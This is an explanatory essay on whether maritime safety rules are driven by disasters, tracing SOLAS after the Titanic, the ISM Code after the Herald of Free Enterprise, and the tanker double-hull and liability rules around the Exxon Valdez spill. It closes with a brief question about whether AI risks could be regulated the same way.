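# Disasters as the main driver of tighter maritime and industrial safety rules, and whether AI can be regulated the same way

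## The claim that safety rules are written after disasters

Maritime safety regulation consists of the treaties and national laws that govern how ships are built, equipped, crewed and operated. The central treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). States adopted the first version in 1914 in response to the sinking of the Titanic in 1912, and replaced it with new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body through which states agree on shipping rules, gives this history in *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

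Popular histories of these rules tend to be organized around shipwrecks. MarineLink's *Disasters at Sea & Their Impact on Shipping Regulation* (2014), a trade-press survey, pairs the Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967 with MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships. It pairs the capsizing of a ferry in 1987 with a code on how shipping companies manage safety, and the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 with the American law that required tankers to have double hulls.

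Many people in the field believe that safety rules almost always follow disasters. Josh Smith, a professor at the US merchant marine academy at Kings Point, told MarineLink that changes in marine safety are "almost exclusively disaster-driven". The author Robert Frump went further, claiming that "changes occur only when there is a meaningful disaster". Louise Sanger, who heads research at the Lloyd's Register Foundation's Heritage Centre, writes in *From Disaster to Framework* that maritime safety is "often only reviewed seriously after catastrophe". IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* describes the organization's own older approach as "largely piecemeal and reactive", with action too often put off until something went wrong and results that often owed more to public opinion and politics than to technical merit.

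The evidence is thinner than this agreement suggests. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) calls the idea that crises spur regulation a "commonplace assertion", so widely held that scholars have left it virtually unexamined. The usual lists of examples are also skewed, because their compilers start from famous rules and look back for a wreck. The lists therefore omit wrecks that led to no new rules and rules that came out of ordinary committee meetings.

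### Three versions of the claim

"Disaster-driven" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that disasters determine when rules change. A proposal may sit in committee for years, with supporters and opponents evenly matched, until an accident wins it enough support to pass. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) interpret the Exxon Valdez spill as an event that overcame a long legislative deadlock. Without the spill, a similar law might have passed years later, in a weaker form, or not at all.

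Another version of the claim is that disasters determine what the rules cover. If so, the rules address the kinds of accidents that have happened and leave gaps for those that haven't. The evidence is mixed. *Maritime human factors and IMO policy* (Schröder-Hinrichs, Hollnagel and colleagues, 2013) reviewed documents submitted to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and found that the typical reaction to an accident was a combination of mainly technical regulations, changed procedures and training. Evaluations of the whole system were rare. The rules did respond to accidents, but they often addressed the immediate cause and seldom the underlying ones.

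Frump's "only" implies something much stronger, that without disasters there would be no new rules at all. This version is the easiest to refute, since a single counterexample is enough, and the nineteenth century supplies some candidates. According to IMO's *Conventions*, states had by then already concluded treaties on tonnage measurement, signalling and the prevention of collisions, and IMO attributes them to the industrial revolution and the growth of trade. (Collision rules may well have had collisions behind them, so the example is cleaner for tonnage than for the rest.)

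Which version of the claim is true affects what advocates of safer ships can do before a disaster. If disasters only determine when a rule is adopted, advocates can draft it now and wait for a chance to get it passed. If disasters also determine the rule's content, drafting in advance is of limited use. If no rule can exist without a disaster, advocates can do nothing until people have died.

### Ratchet, focusing event and policy window

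A ratchet is a pattern in which rules tighten in steps and seldom loosen. The term has been used in regulatory debate for decades. DeLong, in *Repealing Rules*, wrote that regulation had for almost fifty years tended to be "a one-way ratchet". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* reports that US federal agencies add thousands of rules a year to a code of more than 175,000 pages and seldom remove old ones. These figures support the ratchet, but they also suggest that rules can tighten without a catastrophe each time, since there are not thousands of catastrophes a year. Because a rulebook can grow through routine work alone, the claim that safety rules are written after disasters needs separate evidence.

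A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely seen event that puts a problem on the agenda of the public and lawmakers at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it loosely to crises, symbols that catch on, and politicians' own experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997. His version, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, requires an event to be sudden and relatively rare, to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and to become known to policymakers and the public virtually simultaneously. The harm must also fall, or be able to fall, on a definable place or community. An accident that kills nobody can therefore qualify if it shows what could happen next time. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, despite the attention it drew, because the definition excludes harms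 that develop slowly.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The qualifier matters because if an event counted as "focusing" only after the law had changed, it would be true by definition that focusing events change laws.

A policy window, another of Kingdon's ideas, is a short period in which a rule can pass because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his account, in which these come from three streams that run through government largely independently: problems that people want solved, solutions that experts have worked out, and the politics of the moment. An accident acts mainly on the first stream. It can draw everyone's attention to a problem, but it does not supply a drafted regulation or a government majority.

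In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. But reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee a new rule, which is why disasters so often disappoint reformers. On Signé's reading of the same work, whether a window for policy change opens depends on how much the public already cared, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to push for change. DeLeo and colleagues add, from research on floods and other hazards, that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open as experience of the same problem accumulates.

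### From accident to rule

The process that leads from a shipwreck to a rule that changes what happens on board has six steps and can stop at any of them: attention, inquiry, a ready proposal, adoption, entry into force and enforcement.

The loss of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise shows most of the sequence. On the night of 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow door open, flooded and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The disaster drew immediate attention. The inquiry under Lord Justice Sheen looked beyond the crew and found "the disease of sloppiness" in the company's management. IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* recounts that the IMO Assembly asked in the same year for guidelines on the management of ro-ro passenger ships, which vehicles board through doors in the hull. The Assembly adopted guidelines in 1989, and these led to the International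 Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to run an audited safety management system.

Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, traced these deliberations at IMO. IMO was cautious at first and agreed only later that the rules had to be mandatory, with the UK and the Nordic countries doing much of the pushing. The code dealt with the fault that Sheen had stressed, but the SOLAS amendments that made it compulsory date from 1994, seven years after the accident. Amendments on ro-ro ships went through much faster. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* lists a first set that IMO adopted in April 1988 and that took effect on 22 October 1989.

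Attention fades after a disaster, so advocates who only then start drafting a proposal are probably too late. In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how advocates of change hurry to attach an idea they already hold to the problem the event has exposed. Their opponents try to slow the process until the alarm has passed and the costs of acting have become clear.

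### How states make and amend shipping rules

No single government controls a ship. It may be built in one country, owned in another, registered in a third and crewed by people from several more. IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. The flag state, where the ship is registered, has the main duty to make it comply with the treaties and issues the certificates that prove it does. The port state, whose port the ship enters, can inspect it if there are clear grounds to believe that its condition does not match its certificates, and can hold it until it is fit to sail. A port state can also set its own conditions for entry, as the United States did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

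A treaty adopted at a conference binds the states that joined it only once it enters into force. Enough governments must first formally accept it, which can take years. The 1960 version of SOLAS took effect in May 1965 and the 1974 version in May 1980. MARPOL took longer. Too few states ratified the 1973 text, so negotiators merged it with a new protocol in 1978, and it took effect in 1983, by MarineLink's count sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon spill.

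Conventions used to be harder to amend. Under the early ones, a change took effect only after a fixed share of the member states, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it. IMO adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention between 1966 and 1973, but reports that none received enough acceptances. Governments had agreed to these changes at IMO but did not complete the paperwork at home.

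The 1974 convention reversed the default through a procedure called tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of the technical parts of SOLAS now counts as accepted after two years unless more than one third of the member governments object, or governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The Maritime Safety Committee can shorten the period to one year.

UK P&I Club's *SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea) Amendments* puts the membership at 164 states in November 2018. Suppose 100 of them accept an amendment and the other 64 do not respond. The amendment would fail under the old two-thirds rule, which would require 110 acceptances. It would pass under tacit acceptance, which counts silence as acceptance, because blocking it would take 55 objections, or fewer if the objectors own half the tonnage. Amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, so a rule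 no longer depends on dozens of national governments staying interested long after news coverage of a disaster has ended.

Tacit acceptance speeds up a rule that someone has already proposed. To get proposals before an accident, IMO turned to Formal Safety Assessment, a five-step method in which analysts list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, devise measures, compare their costs with their benefits, and make recommendations. Britain brought the idea to IMO in 1993, though the method grew partly out of a disaster, the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a submission by the association of the societies that classify and survey ships, counts more than 15 such studies in about three decades. Some of them led to safer bulk carriers and to work on ferry and container-ship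 fires, but at this rate the method can hardly be the source of most rules. Schröder-Hinrichs and colleagues (2013) found that IMO's work on human error was reactive in the 1990s and that some later rules were proactive, but they thought it too early to confirm a lasting change.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a disaster that changed the rules from one that merely came before them.

The easiest evidence to check is whether a rule followed a disaster, but this is also the weakest evidence that the disaster caused the rule. Ships sink often enough that almost any maritime safety rule will have come within a few years after some accident.

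DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not in itself evidence that anyone learned anything. Many such laws do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. A rule that closely addresses the causes investigators found is much better evidence that the disaster shaped its content.

In Birkland's view, focusing events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but they do not by themselves create new policies. If a rule had already been drafted before an accident, the disaster may explain the rule's timing, but the case does not support the stronger versions of the claim.

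The popular lists leave out what happened after comparable disasters, which is the hardest question to answer. The American freighter Marine Electric, a converted ship from the Second World War, broke up off Virginia in 1983, and 31 of her 34 crew died. The US Coast Guard then tightened its inspections, and about 70 old ships were soon sent for scrap. But ships of that generation had been sinking since the 1950s, killing at least 500 people by Frump's estimate, and the inspectors had kept passing them. MarineLink attributes the different outcome in 1983 to a surviving chief engineer who spoke out about the state of the ships and a scathing report from the Coast Guard's own board of investigation. If that is right, the wreck was necessary for the reform but far from sufficient.

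Writing safety rules after disasters assumes that someone is left to learn from them. When a ship sinks, the rest of the fleet can sail under a better rule. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophic risks is that people cannot learn from experience with them. Whether lawmakers can safely regulate artificial intelligence as they have regulated ships depends on whether it carries risks of this kind, where the first major failure could be irreversible.

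## The Titanic and the SOLAS convention

The Titanic hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912, four days into her first passenger voyage, and sank in under three hours. She carried 20 lifeboats, four more than British law required, and they had room for barely half the people aboard. The shortfall was legal because the required number of boats depended on the size of the ship, not the number of people she carried.

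### The rule that failed

In 1894 the Board of Trade, the British government department that regulated merchant shipping, issued a table that required more lifeboats for ships of greater gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume. The last row required every ship of 10,000 tons or more to carry 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower a boat to the water, with a combined capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships also had to carry extra boats or rafts with three quarters of that capacity, which brought the total to 9,625 cubic feet. At 10 cubic feet per person, this was enough for 962 people.

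The table made sense in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, but the Titanic measured 46,328 tons. Both figures come from *Board of Trade's Administration*, a chapter of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry report by Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry.

By the British count, 2,201 people were aboard, and the lifeboats had 1,178 places. The ship was certified to carry 3,547 people, about three times the boats' capacity. *Points in the Findings*, a newspaper digest of the British report, lists 1,167 places and 711 survivors, which leaves 1,490 dead. The US Senate's investigators counted 1,517 dead, according to a May 1912 press dispatch reproduced by the Museum of the City of San Francisco. The passenger lists were unreliable, and historians still disagree on the exact death toll.

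The lifeboats would have left about 1,000 people behind even if full, and more than 460 places went unused. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Abandoning Ship* describes a crew with no system for loading the boats, no agreement on how many hands each boat needed, and no instructions on how many passengers to put in. A better table would not have been enough without a trained crew.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that he had considered from time to time whether to require more lifeboats and had advised against it. He said Atlantic travel was the safest in the world and a government department should not regulate it "as long as the record was a clean one". He also said that ships were getting stronger, that the companies had agreed on routes that reduced the risk of collision and avoided ice, and that they had begun to fit radio from 1901.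 He thought 16 boats, plus the extra ones, were as many as a crew could launch quickly. More boats, he argued, would mean paying extra hands who had nothing else to do, and owners were already providing more than the law required.

Mersey saw "much force" in this explanation but did not think it justified the delay. A provision made for ships of 10,000 tons could not still be sufficient for ships of 45,000. Chalmers had taken the absence of accidents as a reason to leave the rule alone, so under his approach only an accident could have changed it. The safety record he relied on also left out other countries' ships. The Danish emigrant steamer Norge had struck a reef near Rockall in 1904 and sunk, killing more than 600 people, and it too had far fewer lifeboat places than people on board.

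### Pressure from the other side of the Atlantic

The Senate committee began taking evidence on 19 April 1912, the day after the survivors reached New York, and reported on 28 May. Mersey reported on 30 July. Between the two reports, other governments put pressure on the Board of Trade.

Until then the United States had accepted the inspection certificates of countries whose laws resembled its own. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* proposed to end this arrangement unless those countries revised their laws soon, and to deny any ship a license to carry passengers from American ports until it fully met American rules. This threat from a port state was strong because the Atlantic liners could not do business without New York. The New Zealand Herald's *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912) observed in June that the United States was already forcing the Board to act, and that the British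 dominions were pressing the emigrant lines to carry enough lifeboats.

Shipowners acted on the lifeboat shortage before any rule required them to. Bruce Ismay, president of the company that controlled the Titanic's owners, told the Senate committee that he had ordered every ship in the group to carry no more people than its lifeboats could hold. Other lines were making the same change and advertising it. For many passengers, the shortage ended within weeks because shipowners feared losing business.

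The last of the 24 recommendations in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations* called for an international conference. It opened in London in November 1913, with Mersey presiding. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, thirteen countries attended, six committees divided the work, and the delegates signed a convention of 73 articles on 20 January 1914. The Spectator (1914) called it remarkable that governments had agreed almost unanimously on so technical a subject in two months.

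### From findings to treaty text

Both inquiries recommended lifeboat places for everyone aboard. Mersey added that the number of places should depend on the number of people and no longer on tonnage, regardless of how well the hull was subdivided. Under the old Rule 12, a ship with efficient watertight compartments could halve her extra boats. *Safety at Sea* (1914), a digest from the trade journal Marine Review, reports that Article XL of the convention prohibited a ship from having more people on board at any point in a voyage than she had places in her lifeboats and approved rafts. It also lists a requirement that each boat be strong enough for the crew to lower it fully loaded. Some of the Titanic's officers had sent boats away half empty because they doubted that the boats were strong enough.

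The Senate committee asked for boat drills at least twice a month, four skilled crew members assigned to each lifeboat, and a notice in every cabin showing the way to its assigned boat. Mersey asked for weekly drills. The convention gave each member of the crew an emergency duty and required musters and drills before and during the voyage. States tightened this rule again after the Costa Concordia ran aground in 2012.

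The freighter Californian was stopped in the ice not far from the Titanic, but her only radio operator had gone to bed. The Senate committee therefore wanted an operator on duty day and night, backup power, and a law against interference by amateurs. It also urged Congress to pass S. 6412, a pending bill that became the Radio Act of August 1912. The act introduced federal licences for stations and operators, gave distress calls priority and confined amateurs to short wavelengths. A separate law of July 1912 required the larger passenger ships to carry two operators and keep a constant watch. The 1914 convention extended the duty to carry radio to all merchant ships with 50 or more people on board, including cargo and sailing ships. Ships in its first and second classes had to listen continuously.

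The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry found no breach of the rules in the Titanic's construction. Its *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* states that her bulkheads, the watertight walls across the hull, were higher than the official standard required, and that the Board of Trade had no real power over how a ship was subdivided. The ship sank because water filled the forward compartments, pulled the bow down and spilled over the tops of the bulkheads into one compartment after another.

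The convention limited the length of a ship's watertight compartments using a quantity called floodable length. For each point along the hull, designers had to calculate the longest stretch, centred on that point, that could flood without the ship settling past a line three inches below the deck where the bulkheads ended. As long as the water stayed below that line, it could not spill over the bulkheads. The calculation assumed that water would occupy 60 per cent of a flooded cargo hold, 80 per cent of a steamship's machinery space and 95 per cent of the cabins. The rules derived the maximum length of a compartment from the result, and they were strictest for the longest passenger ships.

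The delegates did not go as far as the inquiries had wanted in requiring ships to have a second skin. The Senate committee had recommended a watertight inner skin reaching above the waterline, and Mersey had asked a committee of experts to study one. According to Marine Review's summary, the convention required ships over 699 feet long to extend their double bottom up the sides to a height of one-tenth of the ship's breadth. On a ship as broad as the Titanic, that would be about nine feet above the keel, slightly lower than the point where the iceberg had opened the Titanic's side, at about ten feet.

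Mersey (1912) concluded in *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* that the Titanic was lost through a collision with an iceberg "brought about by the excessive speed" of the ship. He recommended that when ice is reported near the track, masters should slow down at night or steer well clear, and the convention made this an obligation. The US Navy sent two cruisers to watch the ice in the weeks after the sinking, and American revenue cutters took over in 1913. The convention made the patrol permanent, with the United States continuing to run it and the other governments sharing the cost.

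### A treaty that missed its date

The SOLAS convention drawn up after the Titanic sank was due to take effect on 1 July 1915, but it did not do so because most of the countries that had signed it were by then at war. Short histories of SOLAS often leave this out, which can make it seem that the new rules bound ships from 1914 or 1915.

On 10 August 1914, six days after Britain entered the war, Parliament passed the act that would have applied the convention to British ships. Britain ratified on 30 December, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, reserved the right in a note to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. Of the other twelve countries at the conference, only the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified. The US Senate approved the convention in December on condition that the United States could set higher standards for American and foreign ships, as the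 Lyttelton Times' *Safety at Sea* (1914) reported. The British treaty record shows an American signature but no ratification.

In June 1915 the British government postponed its own act because of "a state of War", according to the order printed in The London Gazette (1915). The minister responsible told the Commons that the act would now take effect on 1 January 1916 (Hansard, 1915). The act could be postponed by no more than a year at a time, so ministers had to keep renewing the postponement. They were still doing so in November 1928, ten years after the armistice, when another order moved the date to 1 January 1930 (The London Gazette, 1928).

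Sources disagree about whether the convention came into force. The UK Parliament's treaty database entry, *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, lists it as in force on 1 July 1915. Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, write that it never came into force as intended. Both may be right. Five governments had ratified the convention, so it may have taken effect among them on paper, but Britain, which had the world's largest merchant fleet, had suspended the law that would have made its shipowners comply.

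The rules reached ships mainly through national law. Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* credits the convention with extensive regulations in Britain, France, the United States and Scandinavia. Britain could do this without the suspended act because the Board of Trade could already change its lifeboat scale by issuing new rules. In an October 1912 debate, a speaker was already describing the old scale in the past tense (Hansard, 1912). In the United States, the Seamen's Act of March 1915 raised the lifeboat requirements, and critics soon linked the extra weight to the capsizing of the Eastland at Chicago. The ice patrol also continued, apart from a break during the war, because it needed only American ships and money from other countries.

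National laws left gaps because shipowners could register elsewhere, and owners bound by a strict law had to compete with owners who were not. The Spectator (1929) complained, for example, that foreign ships calling at British ports did not observe the British load line, the mark that shows how deeply a ship may be loaded. It also noted that the 1914 convention had never clearly separated passenger ships from cargo ships, many of which by then carried passengers regularly.

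Delegates met again in London from 16 April to 31 May 1929 and unanimously approved a new convention, according to Maritime History of the Great Lakes' *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety*. They kept much of the earlier work and updated the 1914 rules on lifeboats, davits and launching gear. The new convention took effect in 1933, twenty-one years after the Titanic sank. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The GDR's rail ferries* describes much of it as out of date by then.

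According to Ships & Ports, the conference that produced the 1929 convention was proposed in 1927, before the liner Vestris sank off Virginia in November 1928 with more than 100 deaths. The wreck therefore did not prompt the conference, though it probably made the delegates' work more urgent.

### What was already under way

New rules followed the sinking of the Titanic, and most of them match what the investigators found. It is harder to tell how many of these rules would have been adopted without the disaster.

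Governments had held international conferences on safety at sea before the Titanic sank in 1912, but none had produced a general safety treaty. In 1889, more than twenty maritime nations met in Washington and revised the rules for preventing collisions. Their programme also covered lifesaving and steamer routes. They considered setting up a permanent international commission but decided against it.

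Radio rules had advanced further before the Titanic sank. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. The Republic's operator called for help by radio, rescuers arrived, and nearly all of the roughly 1,500 people on the two ships survived. In 1910 Congress required ships leaving American ports with 50 or more people on board to carry radio, and the 1914 convention used the same threshold. A collision that killed few people had therefore already led to the basic rule, and the Titanic disaster led to the further requirement that someone listen at all hours.

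The need for the Radio Act also predated the sinking. The Senate had agreed to an international radio convention on 3 April 1912, less than two weeks earlier, and the United States needed a licensing law to comply with it. The disaster sped up the bill and hardened opinion against amateur operators, but Congress would almost certainly have passed a similar law without it.

The sinking of the Republic may have misled people about lifeboats. The ship stayed afloat for more than a day, and her boats only had to ferry people to nearby ships. Anyone who expected future accidents to be similar could conclude that a liner needed radio and a strong hull more than a lifeboat seat for everyone.

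That view strongly influenced the review of the lifeboat scale, which was well advanced by April 1912. After questions in Parliament, the Board of Trade asked its senior officers in February 1911 to draft an extension of the scale. All of them suggested a large increase, and the Board's principal ship surveyor, a Mr Archer, made the most demanding proposal. The Board then consulted its Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee, whose report appears in the *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry.

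The committee proposed dividing the old top row into five bands, starting at 10,000, 12,000, 20,000, 35,000 and 45,000 tons. The number of boats would rise from 16 in the lowest band to 24 in the highest. The committee also wanted radio on every passenger ship of 10,000 tons or more. But it would have excused ships with radio and efficient watertight compartments from carrying the additional boats and rafts required of emigrant ships. The table shows what each scale would have meant for a ship of the Titanic's size.

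| Scale | Capacity required (cubic feet) | People it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force since 1894 | 9,625 | 962 |
| The same, with the Rule 12 reduction | 7,562 | 756 |
| Archer's proposal, February 1911 | 24,937 | about 2,490 |
| The same, with his reduction for watertight compartments | not given | 1,750 |
| Advisory committee's proposal, July 1911 | 14,525 | about 1,450 |
| The same, with its exemption for compartments and radio | 8,300 | 830 |
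| *Places the Titanic carried* | | *1,178* |
| *People aboard* | | *2,201* |

The Titanic had radio and, in Mersey's view, probably had efficient watertight compartments, so 830 lifeboat places would have been legally sufficient for her under the committee's proposed reform. That was fewer than the existing law required and fewer than she carried.

The Board had not accepted the scheme. It replied to the committee on 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, and asked for a thorough revision. It saw no reason why new ships could not have more davits. Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier and that the disaster did not prompt it. So even without the sinking, the rules of 1913 might have been stricter than the committee wanted. But the same letter warned against imposing heavy costs on existing ships, and even Archer had been willing to allow fewer boats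 on ships with better bulkheads. He told the inquiry that the sinking had changed his mind and that Rule 12 should be dropped.

The principle that eventually prevailed was much older. In 1886 a committee of the Board's own officers visited the emigrant ships and found that the law required a vessel carrying 1,200 people to have boats for only 216. They recommended doubling the boats and persuading owners to add rafts until there was room for everyone. In 1887 a House of Commons committee said the law should compel ships to carry whatever would best save all on board in moderate weather. Parliament passed an act in 1888, apparently as a result. The officers had noted that the emigrant trade had recently been remarkably free of loss of life, so no great Atlantic disaster had prompted the change. This counts against the view that rules change only after disasters. But foresight had limited effect,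 because by 1894 the officials had turned the goal of safety for all into a table based on tonnage.

The Titanic disaster most strongly affected the content of the lifeboat rule. Until then, most experts had favoured letting ships carry fewer lifeboats if they had enough watertight bulkheads, and the disaster ended that allowance. For radio, it mainly affected the timing of regulation and led lawmakers to close a gap in an existing law.

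Earlier disasters with similar lessons did not lead to a world conference. Eight years before the Titanic sank, the loss of the Norge exposed the shortage of lifeboats, and that same month the excursion steamer General Slocum burned in New York with about 1,000 deaths. The Titanic differed in being new, British and famous, with prominent Americans among the dead. She was also bound for a port whose government could shut out ships that failed to meet its standards. It is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most, but only the last gave a foreign government direct power over British ships.

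### Later passenger-ship accidents

The SOLAS rules on passenger ships kept growing after 1929, and four accidents account for many of the best-known additions.

The American liner Morro Castle caught fire off New Jersey on 8 September 1934, and more than 130 people died. Much of her interior was wood, and the crew fought the fire badly. The United States responded over the next few years with rules for fire-resistant construction. The American method, which divides the ship with walls that do not burn, became one of three that the 1948 SOLAS convention allowed.

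These requirements did not apply to older ships such as the Yarmouth Castle, a cruise ship built in 1927. She burned on the way from Miami to Nassau on 13 November 1965, killing about 90 people. Within a year, states agreed to apply stricter fire rules to existing passenger ships, but these amendments, like others before tacit acceptance was introduced, never received enough acceptances to take effect. The United States again used access to its ports to enforce higher standards. A law of November 1966 barred large passenger ships that did not meet the new fire standard from taking on passengers at US ports from 1968. Most other countries had to wait for the 1974 convention, which took effect in 1980.

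The International Safety Management Code, which followed the loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987, became compulsory for passenger ships worldwide only on 1 July 1998.

On 28 September 1994 the sea tore the bow visor off the ferry Estonia in a Baltic storm and flooded its car deck, killing 852 people. In response, the European Union brought the code forward to July 1996 for ferries serving its ports. A SOLAS conference in November 1995 tightened the stability rules for ferries, including those already in service, but the delegates could not agree on a worldwide requirement that ferries survive with water on the car deck. In February 1996 a group of north-west European states agreed in Stockholm that their own ferries must stay upright after damage with up to half a metre of water on the deck.

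## The Exxon Valdez and the double-hull rule

Governments began to regulate tanker design to reduce oil spills only in the 1970s, when tankers had grown so large that a single wreck could foul a whole coast. The double hull was first proposed in that decade, though most people now associate it with the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. American officials asked other governments to adopt a weaker version in 1973 and again in 1978, both times without success.

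### Three spills before 1989

The Torrey Canyon struck a reef off the Scilly Isles on 18 March 1967 with about 120,000 tons of crude oil aboard. Oil reached beaches in Cornwall and Brittany, and the clean-up cost $15 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Oil Spills* (1977).

The wreck led to MARPOL, but the text that states adopted in 1973 focused largely on oil that crews discharged on purpose. A tanker sailing back without cargo needs seawater as ballast to stay steady. If the crew pump this water into the empty cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil, and they later pump the mixture overboard. The focus on deliberate discharges was sensible because they were a bigger problem than accidents. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Report to Congress* (1978) estimates that tankers released about 1.35 million tons of oil a year, with 80 per cent coming from washing and ballasting cargo tanks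 and 15 per cent from accidents.

The American delegation to the 1973 conference also wanted protection against wrecks, so it asked for double bottoms, which add a second layer of plating beneath the cargo tanks but not along the sides. The conference rejected the idea. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Oil Transportation by Tankers*, written for Congress in 1975, listed double bottoms and double hulls among the possible technical improvements.

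The Coast Guard then tried a cheaper approach. Some new tankers had separate ballast tanks that never held oil and were empty whenever the ship was loaded. Placed along the hull, these tanks could act as a buffer in an accident. In January 1976 the Coast Guard required this layout on new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tons (dwt), a measure of how much weight a ship can carry. But about 80 per cent of the tankers that called at American ports were smaller.

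On 15 December 1976 the Argo Merchant, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground southeast of Nantucket because of a navigational error. The ship broke up and spilled nearly all of its 27,000 tons of heating oil, though the wind carried the oil out to sea. Several other foreign tankers had accidents near the United States that winter. President Carter appointed a task force, and in March 1977 he asked for double bottoms on new tankers. The U.S. Coast Guard (1977) published draft rules two months later that would have applied to American and foreign ships of more than 20,000 dwt. A Senate bill, S. 682, would have gone further by requiring full double hulls on tankers ordered after 1 January 1978. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously.

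The United States took its proposal to a conference in London in February 1978 and again got less than it wanted. IMO's *Tanker safety* describes how the delegates extended the protective placement of ballast tanks to many more new tankers, but they did not require double bottoms. That October, Congress passed S. 682, which included the London standards instead of a double-hull requirement.

There were respectable reasons for the compromise. The Coast Guard conceded in its own report that there was no clear evidence that the bottom was the best place for ballast tanks. American officials also preferred an international agreement. Since 1972 the Coast Guard had had the power to turn away foreign tankers that did not meet American standards, but had not used it. The Environmental Law Reporter wrote that this was "doubtless for political reasons", such as fear of retaliation against American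 ships.

On 16 March 1978, a month after the London conference, the steering gear of the Amoco Cadiz failed off Brittany. The ship drifted onto rocks and spilled its whole cargo of about 220,000 tons of crude oil, in the largest tanker spill until then. European governments responded with inspections and did not change the design rules. They had just agreed to check the living and working conditions of crews on foreign ships, and after the wreck they replaced that agreement with a broader one, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on port state control. It took effect on 1 July 1982, and its members agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports, according to the National Academies.

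### The bills that stalled

Congress was also deciding who should pay for a spill. Under the 1977 law, a shipowner's liability for the government's clean-up costs was capped at $100 per ton of the ship or $14 million. For other damage, the owner owed no more than the value of the ship and cargo at the end of the voyage, which was nothing if the ship sank.

The Carter administration and a House committee both proposed raising the limit to $300 a ton and making owners liable even if they had not been negligent. A $200 million fund, paid for by a levy of three cents a barrel, would cover what owners did not. The Environmental Law Reporter expected Congress to pass such a law that session. The one possible obstacle it noted was the question of whether the federal law should override state liability laws.

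Congress considered similar bills through the 1980s, but none became law. Shipowners and oil companies wanted a single national limit on liability, preferably the one in the international treaties. Coastal states wanted to keep their own laws, many of which set no limit. Most members of Congress agreed that the old law was inadequate, but each side could block a bill it disliked.

### The spill and the next seventeen months

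Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It had left the shipping lane to avoid ice and did not turn back in time. Anderson writes in *Proposals for Legislative Reform Following the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* that the ship was carrying more than 1.2 million barrels of crude oil and lost nearly 240,000. American agencies usually put the loss slightly higher, at about 11 million gallons, or roughly 260,000 barrels. This was about a sixth of what the Amoco Cadiz had spilled, but the oil came ashore in a nearly untouched part of the United States, and television showed it for weeks.

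Other tanker accidents kept the subject in the news while Congress was negotiating. In June 1989 the World Prodigy grounded off Newport, Rhode Island, and within a day the Presidente Rivera ran aground in the Delaware River. Oil from the American Trader fouled beaches in southern California in February 1990, and in June the Mega Borg exploded and burned in the Gulf of Mexico. By Anderson's figures, the first two ships spilled 10,000 and 2,000 barrels, a small fraction of the Alaskan spill. Anderson nevertheless thinks the reaction to these accidents finally pushed Congress to act.

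The House and the Senate passed the final text of the Oil Pollution Act (OPA 90) with no votes against it, and President Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. Congress settled the old dispute in favour of the states, which kept their own liability laws. According to Price (1991), in *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, the act raised the federal liability limit from $150 to $1,200 per ton and set up a $1 billion fund, financed by a charge of five cents a barrel.

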